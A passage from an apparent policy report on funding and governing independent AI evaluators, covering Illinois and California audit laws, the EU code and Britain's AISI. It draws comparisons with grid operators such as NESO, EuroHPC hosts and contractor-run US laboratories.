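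Donors can pay for tests that no developer would commission, and can refuse industry money. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, says in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that it takes no corporate donations. But donors' grants can be small. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, lists a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force to test for manipulation on behalf of the EU's AI Office. A single company's $10 million contribution to the proposed fund would pay for 50 such grants.

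That grant also shows that a government body may rely on private money to prepare its tests. Public funding gives an evaluator the state's standing and means it doesn't need repeat business, but it doesn't make the evaluator neutral in every respect. A government may want its own country's companies to look good, or may cut an agency whose findings it dislikes.

Membership foundations mainly support shared tests. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include chip makers and AI developers, publishes benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and the safety of models. The Eclipse Foundation announced *Eclipse PanEval*, an open-source evaluation platform in Europe that builds on work from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence but has its own code. The foundation says no single organisation controls the project and that companies, academics and independent developers can contribute on equal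 terms, but the announcement doesn't include a budget.

A public benchmark can withstand a funding shortfall better than a team of testers can, because its questions and code remain available when nobody is paying for new ones. But developers may train on public questions. Foundation members that sell AI also have an interest in which tests the foundation adopts, even if no single member can control it.

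Donated credits are the weakest basis for independence. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free model access and computing credits. The companies can withdraw that support. Credits can also lose value when chips are scarce. If the price of a GPU-hour rises from $2 to $3, a $90,000 credit buys 30,000 hours instead of 45,000.

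A levy with centrally assigned testers seems best for routine tests that every large developer must take. Philanthropy seems better for new kinds of tests, because a regulator can only assign tests that already exist. No one appears to have tried such a levy in AI, so this judgement rests largely on one experiment with factories.

### What the rules require

#### Illinois

Illinois has the most specific rules on payment. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, described the state as the only one to require independent audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

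Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays cannot depend on the results. The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs. This could be a considerable change, because most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

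Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can redact trade secrets and security information, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The copy it sends to the state is redacted as well.

These rules address the crudest kind of pressure and some of the control over publication. The developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, so the $800,000 loss in the earlier example would be just as large. The law doesn't provide for a central pool, random assignment or repeat checks. It also leaves room for dispute about what counts as a financial interest, for example when an auditor and a developer run a joint business. The report must disclose conflicts involving the auditor's individual staff, but the law has no explicit rule disqualifying anyone because of them.

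The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, including whether the developer follows the safety framework it wrote. A developer with an unambitious framework could therefore pass. The auditor doesn't have to run its own tests of the model.

#### California

California has focused on who may call themselves an AI auditor. The governor signed two bills together, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, which can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

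SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating the verification organisations, with working groups to help it develop standards. Each organisation must later report every year to the agency and the legislature.

Under an early version of SB 813, if a developer was sued over harm from a certified model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. This would have made certification very valuable and given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The official summary of the final version doesn't include the presumption. Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the bill's source, takes no corporate money, but a sponsor that is independent of industry can still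 propose a scheme that gives developers bad incentives.

An early version of AB 1405, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, restricted auditors that the audited company had employed in the previous 12 months. It also created a fund to run the scheme from money the agency collected. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the version it examined would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000, which a small non-profit might not be able to afford. Rules meant to protect independence could then leave developers with fewer auditors to choose from, mostly large firms with other business to protect.

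#### Europe and the White House accord

Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models should use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. They can go without external evaluators if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception makes funding more important, because a shortfall that closes several evaluators could also excuse developers from outside testing. The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, as noted in the international network's guidance, so a regulator could in principle order repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

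The promise in September's White House accord to use outside auditors or evaluators is not legally binding. A company that disliked its auditor's first report could hire a different auditor for the second and risk little more than bad publicity.

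## How non-owning operators compare with owner-operators

Owner-operators can borrow against their machines and have more to lose than non-owning operators, but they also have a reason to favour themselves. Organisations handle this trade-off in several ways, and some fall between the two types. No study seems to compare owner-operators and non-owning operators directly for AI.

### Who pays for large computers and who runs them

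A commercial cloud company is the simplest owner-operator. Its investors and lenders pay for the chips, its customers' fees cover the running costs, and nobody has to renew its right to operate. It can order more chips as soon as it expects to sell time on them. Customers can leave if they dislike the price, but they have no say in how the company divides scarce chips between them and its own AI projects.

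A university that owns a cluster has much less money. A public grant often pays for most of the hardware, and the university must then pay for staff and electricity, sometimes with a further grant like the one that extended Bridges-2. When the grant ends, the university still owns the machine and can keep it running for its own researchers, even if nobody pays it to serve outsiders.

There are two intermediate forms, in which one public owner hires an operator.

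#### EuroHPC's hosts

The EU and European countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. It owns its most powerful machines, and national computing centres called hosting entities run them. For example, EuroHPC owns LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, and a Finnish non-profit company called CSC runs it.

The EU pays up to half the purchase price and up to half the running costs of machines in this class, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. Each side allocates a share of the computing time proportional to what it paid, so CSC runs LUMI from day to day but doesn't choose who gets the EU's share.

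A hosting agreement covers a single machine and sets the level of service. When the machine gets old, EuroHPC can sell it, scrap it or transfer it to the host. A centre that wants another one has to compete again, as CSC did in 2024 when it won the right to host LUMI's successor. The competition gives hosts a reason to perform well, though an existing host has a big advantage because it already has the building, power supply and staff.

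The European Court of Auditors warned that EuroHPC's industry members had contributed far less in kind than the EU had planned. Such shortfalls are a common weakness of pools that depend on companies' promises, and this one is weak evidence of how well the hosts run the machines.

#### AI gigafactories

The EU's planned AI gigafactories would give private investors a much larger role. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five sites, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. It later proposed changing EuroHPC's rules so that the EU would pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment and the participating countries would pay at least as much.

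If the equipment for one site cost €4 billion, the EU would pay up to €680 million. If the countries matched that, private partners would have to provide the remaining €2.64 billion. They would expect control in return, so the EU would be closer to a large customer than to an owner that hires a host. This arrangement could produce far more computing power than public budgets alone, but researchers and start-ups would depend on the access the EU had secured before the money was spent.

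#### Contractor-run US laboratories

Contractors run 16 of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit Battelle, has run Oak Ridge since 2000. The government pays for the buildings and computers and reimburses the running costs. The contractor also earns a fee that depends partly on a yearly performance grade. A programme called INCITE allocates about 60% of the time on the main open-science computers at Oak Ridge and Argonne after outside review, so the contractors don't choose most of the users.

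These contracts usually start with a five-year term. The department can extend them for good performance or hold a new competition, as it did for the Los Alamos laboratory. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from the laboratory burst in an underground store in New Mexico. The department cut the contractor's fee for that year by about 90%, and a different contractor took over in 2018. The site, equipment and most of the staff stayed.

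An operator that owns nothing can still face a serious penalty if it has a fee and a contract to lose. But the store's closure, which lasted nearly three years, cost the government far more than the tens of millions of dollars in fees that the operator lost.

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has had the department's contract management on its high-risk list since 1990, largely because of weak supervision of contractors. In 2009 it took the science laboratories off the list but kept the nuclear weapons and clean-up programmes on it. The same legal form therefore seems to work much better in some parts of the department than in others. When the government repays a contractor's costs, it needs staff who know enough to question them.

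### Who controls AI tests

Developers' in-house teams, which run most of the evaluations reported in system cards, are the owner-operators of AI testing. They can test a model every day during training, look at its internals, and use the company's chips. They don't have to ask another organisation for anything, but they need their own managers, who want to sell the model, to give them time before a launch and permission to publish.

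Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science ministry, has a public budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It writes its own tests and runs them on open-source software that it built. No developer can cut its funding or replace it with a more lenient tester.

But AISI has no legal power to demand a model. It tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024 because the companies agreed. For each test, it has to ask for early access, enough time, a version without safeguards, and information about how the developer trained the model. A developer can legally refuse, though it would lose some goodwill with the British government.

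AISI may soon need to ask developers for more. Britain coordinates the international network of government testing bodies in 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree on the need to test whole AI systems as well as models, but not yet on how. A system includes the tools and software around a model, which the developer usually controls too. The members also haven't settled what evaluators should prioritise when money, people and time are limited.

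Ministers can influence these priorities, so AISI is neutral between developers but not independent of politics. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

A commercial testing firm such as Irregular, which specialises in security, controls its own staff, tasks and simulated networks. It can hire quickly when a client pays, without waiting for a government budget. Like AISI, it has to ask the developer for access, but it also has to ask the developer for its next contract. A client can sue the firm for breach of contract, but the public usually can't, and the firm may have too little money to pay for serious damage.

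### What grid research concludes about ISOs and ITSOs

Research on electricity supports keeping the grid's operator separate from power stations, but is much less clear about whether the operator should own the lines. *Global Trends in Electricity Transmission System Operation* (Chawla and Pollitt, about 2013) found a significant move away from vertically integrated utilities, but left open which arrangement would win. *Ownership Unbundling of Electricity Distribution Networks* (Nillesen and Pollitt, 2019) described an emerging consensus that countries should separate the lines and their operation, or at least the operation, from the rest of the industry. The first arrangement is an ITSO and the second is an ISO, so the consensus doesn't settle whether the operator should own the lines.

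Pollitt's preference for the ITSO and the hybrid is based on case studies of nine leading reformers, including Britain, New Zealand, Texas and PJM. All had a system operator independent of power generation, and good results appeared under both ITSOs and ISOs. Britain's transmission charges fell by 30% in real terms from 1993 to 2005 under an ITSO. In New York, one study estimated the net yearly benefit of replacing the old power pool with an ISO at 5% of production and fixed operating costs. These figures measure different things, so they can't show which model is better.

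His method also has a weakness, because he chose the nine for their successful reforms, and a feature they share may be just as common where reforms went less well. He partly answered this by noting that none of the disappointing reforms he considered, in places such as Germany, France and California, had an ITSO. But these are only three examples, and he accepted that the lack of an ITSO was clearly not the only problem. He prepared the paper for Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, which supported the work.

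#### Why the effect of ownership is hard to isolate

Countries that separate their grids usually make other changes at about the same time, such as privatisation, retail competition and new price controls, so it is hard to tell how much of any later fall in prices came from separation. Pollitt cites a study by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics that found this overlap in the EU, where separation went together with retail competition, access rules and better management of congestion.

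The statistical studies Pollitt reviewed have conflicting results. Copenhagen Economics found lower electricity prices where separation had gone further, while Hattori and Tsutsui found that separation seemed to raise prices. But Hattori and Tsutsui put American ISOs, legally separate companies and fully separate owners into one category, so their result can't show whether an ISO does better than an ITSO. A third study found that industrial gas prices were about 15% lower in countries with a separate transmission operator, but Pollitt noted that countries with cheap gas might have been more willing to separate.

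Later work didn't remove the uncertainty. In *Regulating the Electricity System Operator*, Anaya and Pollitt judged that the ISO model seemed successful in the United States, but that the operators themselves had some cost problems.

#### What happened when New Zealand forced a separation

In 1998 New Zealand made the companies that owned local power networks stop selling electricity to customers. The new retailers all merged with power generators, and the three largest retailers' share of the market rose from 37% to 70%. Network costs per unit fell by about a quarter, but the network companies kept the savings as higher margins. The average customer lost power for 77 minutes a year instead of 125 but had slightly more interruptions. Nillesen and Pollitt estimated the one-off cost at €130 per customer. New Zealand relaxed the rules after a review in 2009.

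Dansk Energi, the Danish energy industry's association, funded the 2019 version of this research while Denmark was considering a similar law. The case also concerns local networks and retail sales, so it is weak evidence about who should run a national grid. But it shows that companies regroup after a forced separation, sometimes in ways that leave customers with less choice. A government that made cloud companies sell their AI businesses would need to watch who bought them.

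### Why Britain moved away from the ITSO

National Grid never fully fitted the ITSO category, because in Scotland it ran lines that other companies owned. In April 2019 it moved its system operator into a legally separate company within the group. Ofgem said this would help reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest, and promised to review how well the separation worked.

Ofgem's *Review of GB energy system operation* (2021) looked at what the system operator would have to do for Britain to reach net zero emissions. Current News' *Ofgem calls for independent system operator* reports that Ofgem recommended making the operator fully independent of National Grid, because National Grid's ownership of lines could still create conflicts of interest even though the two were legally separate.

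According to Current News' *Brearley doubles down on Ofgem independent system operator call*, Ofgem's chief executive, Jonathan Brearley, was worried about National Grid's future decisions, such as how to meet demand from electric cars. He said the regulator wasn't "saying anything about National Grid's decision making today". An adviser might recommend new lines or paying drivers to charge at night, and a group that earns a regulated return on lines would have a reason to prefer the lines.

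Pollitt had listed an ITSO's incentive to add capacity as one of its advantages. That incentive became a problem once the operator also had to advise the country on how much capacity to build. Deciding which power station runs at noon has only a small effect on the profits of the operator's owner, but helping to decide where tens of billions of pounds should go could have a very large effect.

The energy ministry of the time, BEIS, and the regulator, Ofgem, then proposed a new body to cover electricity and gas. They wanted it to be independent of commercial energy interests and day-to-day government control. The government confirmed it would pay £630 million for National Grid's operator, according to The Independent's *UK power system boss*. The new body, NESO, took over in October 2024. It belongs to the state but doesn't own the lines.

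#### How Britain pays and regulates NESO

NESO passes its costs on to consumers and is not allowed to make a lasting profit or loss. Ofgem's *Decision on the enduring regulatory framework for NESO* (2025) sets out the rules that have applied since April 2026. NESO publishes a business plan every two years, and Ofgem publicly grades its performance every year. A panel of customers and consumers, chaired by an Ofgem appointee, writes its own report to inform the grade.

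One respondent wanted Ofgem to bring back financial incentives for the organisation as a whole, like those National Grid once had. Ofgem refused because it considered mechanical targets ineffective for a body like NESO and preferred to rely on reputation and managers' pay. NESO must consider its grade and any enforcement action when it sets senior managers' performance pay, but its board decides how. If the board ignores the grades, Ofgem could introduce stricter rules, such as a power to block bonuses.

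Ofgem can still fine NESO for breaking its licence, but expects to rely more on ordering it to fix breaches. This makes sense because consumers would probably pay a £10 million fine through their bills, as they did with PJM's fine.

#### What reviews have found

In its *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance* (2026), Ofgem judged that NESO had met expectations overall in the year to March 2026. NESO fully achieved three of its eight objectives, made satisfactory progress on four, and fell short on one, the reform of the queue for connecting new projects to the grid, where it missed deadlines and made inaccurate offers.

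NESO scored below expectations on value for money. It spent £686 million against a plan of £690 million, but it had put off £34 million of spending. Without that delay, it would have spent about £30 million more than planned. Ofgem found no obvious waste, but said NESO hadn't shown that it was weighing costs against benefits consistently. NESO accepted the criticism of both its connections work and its evidence on value.

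Grid operators sometimes pass over a cheaper supplier for a more expensive one, often for technical reasons. Ofgem's assessment found that this had become less common, but by less than it had expected and unevenly across types of technology. NESO has no power stations to favour, so the cause is probably old software or engineers' habits. Users of a compute pool could also get uneven access if its scheduler worked badly with newer chips.

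*Delays to electricity grid upgrades risk higher consumer bills*, a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, examined a £70 billion programme. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) recommends upgrades, the regulator Ofgem approves the investment, and three private companies own the lines and build the new ones. NESO named three projects that needed to go faster to meet the government's clean power target for 2030, and eight more that would save money if they were built faster. None of the 11 has sped up significantly.

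When transmission lines are too small, NESO mostly pays wind farms to switch off and gas plants to switch on. These payments came to £1.9 billion in 2025–26, almost three times NESO's own spending, and could reach £7.8 billion by 2030. NESO has the information to foresee the problem but can't build anything to prevent it.

The National Audit Office also reports that the share of projects that received a connection offer for the date they wanted fell from 64% in 2019–20 to 16% in 2023–24. National Grid still owned the operator throughout that period, which is a reason not to blame the new structure for every problem.

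#### The June heatwave

In June 2026 record temperatures strained the grid, and whistleblowers alleged that managers had concealed the risk of blackouts. Ofgem's July *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat* said that customers had lost no power and that meeting demand had never been a concern. Ofgem oversaw an inquiry by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland and ordered NESO to analyse the events.

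LBC's *Boss of Britain’s grid operator quits after power supply warnings* reports that the lawyers found no evidence for the allegations but found problems with culture, governance and control. Several witnesses said senior managers didn't understand the control room or the pressure on its staff.

On 3 December a minister told Parliament that the usual safety margin might have been below the required level during the heatwave. His earlier assurance had relied on NESO's own assessment, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek report relaying the Guardian's account. NESO announced its chief executive's resignation the same day the minister spoke. Ofgem has until 31 March 2027 to publish its conclusions, according to UA.News' *Розслідування виявило проблеми культури й контролю в Neso Британії*.

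The episode shows that public ownership can produce personal consequences without a fine, and that the government and the regulator depend heavily on the operator for the facts. It doesn't prove that an ITSO would have done better, since National Grid would have faced the same heat and power station failures.

A smaller problem, which follows more directly from owning so little, is that a non-owning operator has few assets to borrow against. UA.News' *CEO of British grid operator Neso resigns*, a summary of a City A.M. article, reports that NESO had to extend a £1 billion credit facility from the Treasury because the cost of balancing the grid had exceeded what it could recover through bills. National Grid, which owns power lines, could have borrowed against them.

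### The five points compared

For the three testing bodies in the table, "fair access" means equal treatment of different developers, and "several owners" means companies with rival models.

| Arrangement | Ability to expand | Cost control | Fair access | Accountability for failure | Joining several owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial cloud | Borrows and builds when demand rises | Competition, if customers can switch | Can favour its own AI projects | Loses customers, though contracts often cap damages | Would usually have to buy the others out |
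| University-owned machine | Waits for the next grant | Limited budget | Own researchers may come first | Funder can refuse the next grant | Difficult without a separate pool |
| EuroHPC host | Depends on EuroHPC and its members | Funders share the costs | Each funder allocates its own share | Can lose the next machine | Several countries fund one machine |
| Contractor-run US laboratory | Depends on Congress | Needs close supervision | Outside reviewers choose many users | Can lose its fee and contract | Usually has one owner |
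| National Grid before 2024 | Could finance its own lines | Profited from savings | Possible bias towards new lines | Shareholders could lose money | Also ran Scottish lines |
| PJM | Plans lines that others build | Passes costs to customers | No stake, but members elect the board | Customers may pay its fines | Strong |
| NESO | Plans lines that others build | Below expectations in 2025–26 | No stake in the lines | Public grades, orders and managers' pay | Runs three companies' lines |
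| In-house AI testers | Strong, if managers agree | Employer sets the budget | Usually test only their employer's models | Employer answers for the model | Very difficult |
| AISI | Depends on the public budget | Normal public spending rules | No stake in any developer | Answers to ministers | Strong, if developers agree |
| Commercial testing firm | Grows with its clients | Competition, if there are enough firms | Large clients may get better treatment | Can lose contracts, but may have few assets | Strong, if clients trust it |

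The entries on accountability are the most open to dispute. A fine on National Grid would have hurt its shareholders, which should have made them press for better management. NESO has no private shareholders, but its chief executive has already lost his job over a period in which no customer lost power. The prospect of losing their jobs may frighten managers more than a fine that a large company can easily pay, but it may also make them less open about near misses.

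Cost control is contested too. National Grid had a financial incentive to run the system cheaply, and evidence from its early years suggests that the incentive worked. But if it had also advised Britain to build unnecessary lines, those lines could have cost much more than it saved. NESO received its poor grade for weak evidence of value, which doesn't show that its costs were high.

The entry on National Grid and Scotland shows that an owner-operator can sometimes run other companies' property. That arrangement was easier because National Grid didn't sell electricity and had a strong regulator. A cloud company that asked Amazon and Google to let it run their spare chips would have neither advantage.

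### The case for owner-operators

Suppose researchers are waiting three weeks for time on a cluster. An owner-operator that sees this queue can borrow against its existing machines and order 500 more chips. It takes the loss if demand disappears, so it has a good reason to check its forecast. A non-owning operator can see the same queue, but it has to persuade somebody else that the queue is real and will last, and that the terms won't get worse later. Britain's 11 stalled projects show how long this can take, even when a public body has named the lines and a regulator wants them built.

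Ownership also makes penalties simpler. A regulator can fine an owner-operator without working out who will ultimately pay, and a customer with a valid claim can usually collect. The US laboratories show that a fee and a competitive contract can partly substitute for ownership, but only if the government keeps enough experts to supervise the contractor and has a realistic alternative to it.

This argument is strongest where demand changes quickly and users can go elsewhere, as in much of the market for AI computing. It is weaker for a pool whose users can't afford the alternatives and so can't punish the owner by leaving.

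### The case for non-owning operators

Some owners will never let a rival run their property, whatever penalties the rival would face for abusing it. In AI testing, this is a nearly decisive reason to use an operator that isn't an owner. OpenAI won't give Anthropic's in-house testers an unreleased model and its training records, and Anthropic won't do so for OpenAI, so only a body that owns neither company's models can run the same confidential tests on both. The reason is weaker for sharing computing power, which is less sensitive.

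A non-owning operator also has less to gain from cheating, which matters when cheating is hard to detect. Suppose an owner-operator can make £1 million by quietly moving its own jobs up the queue, and the chance that anyone notices is 5%. A fine has to be at least £20 million to make this unprofitable. If better record-keeping raises the chance to 20%, a £5 million fine is enough, but somebody has to pay for the records and read them. An operator with no jobs in the queue doesn't have this £1 million to gain.

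This argument covers only motives that come from ownership. A non-owning operator still faces pressure from suppliers, funders and future employers. But a regulator would have fewer motives to watch for, and could spend more time checking whether the operator was doing its job well.
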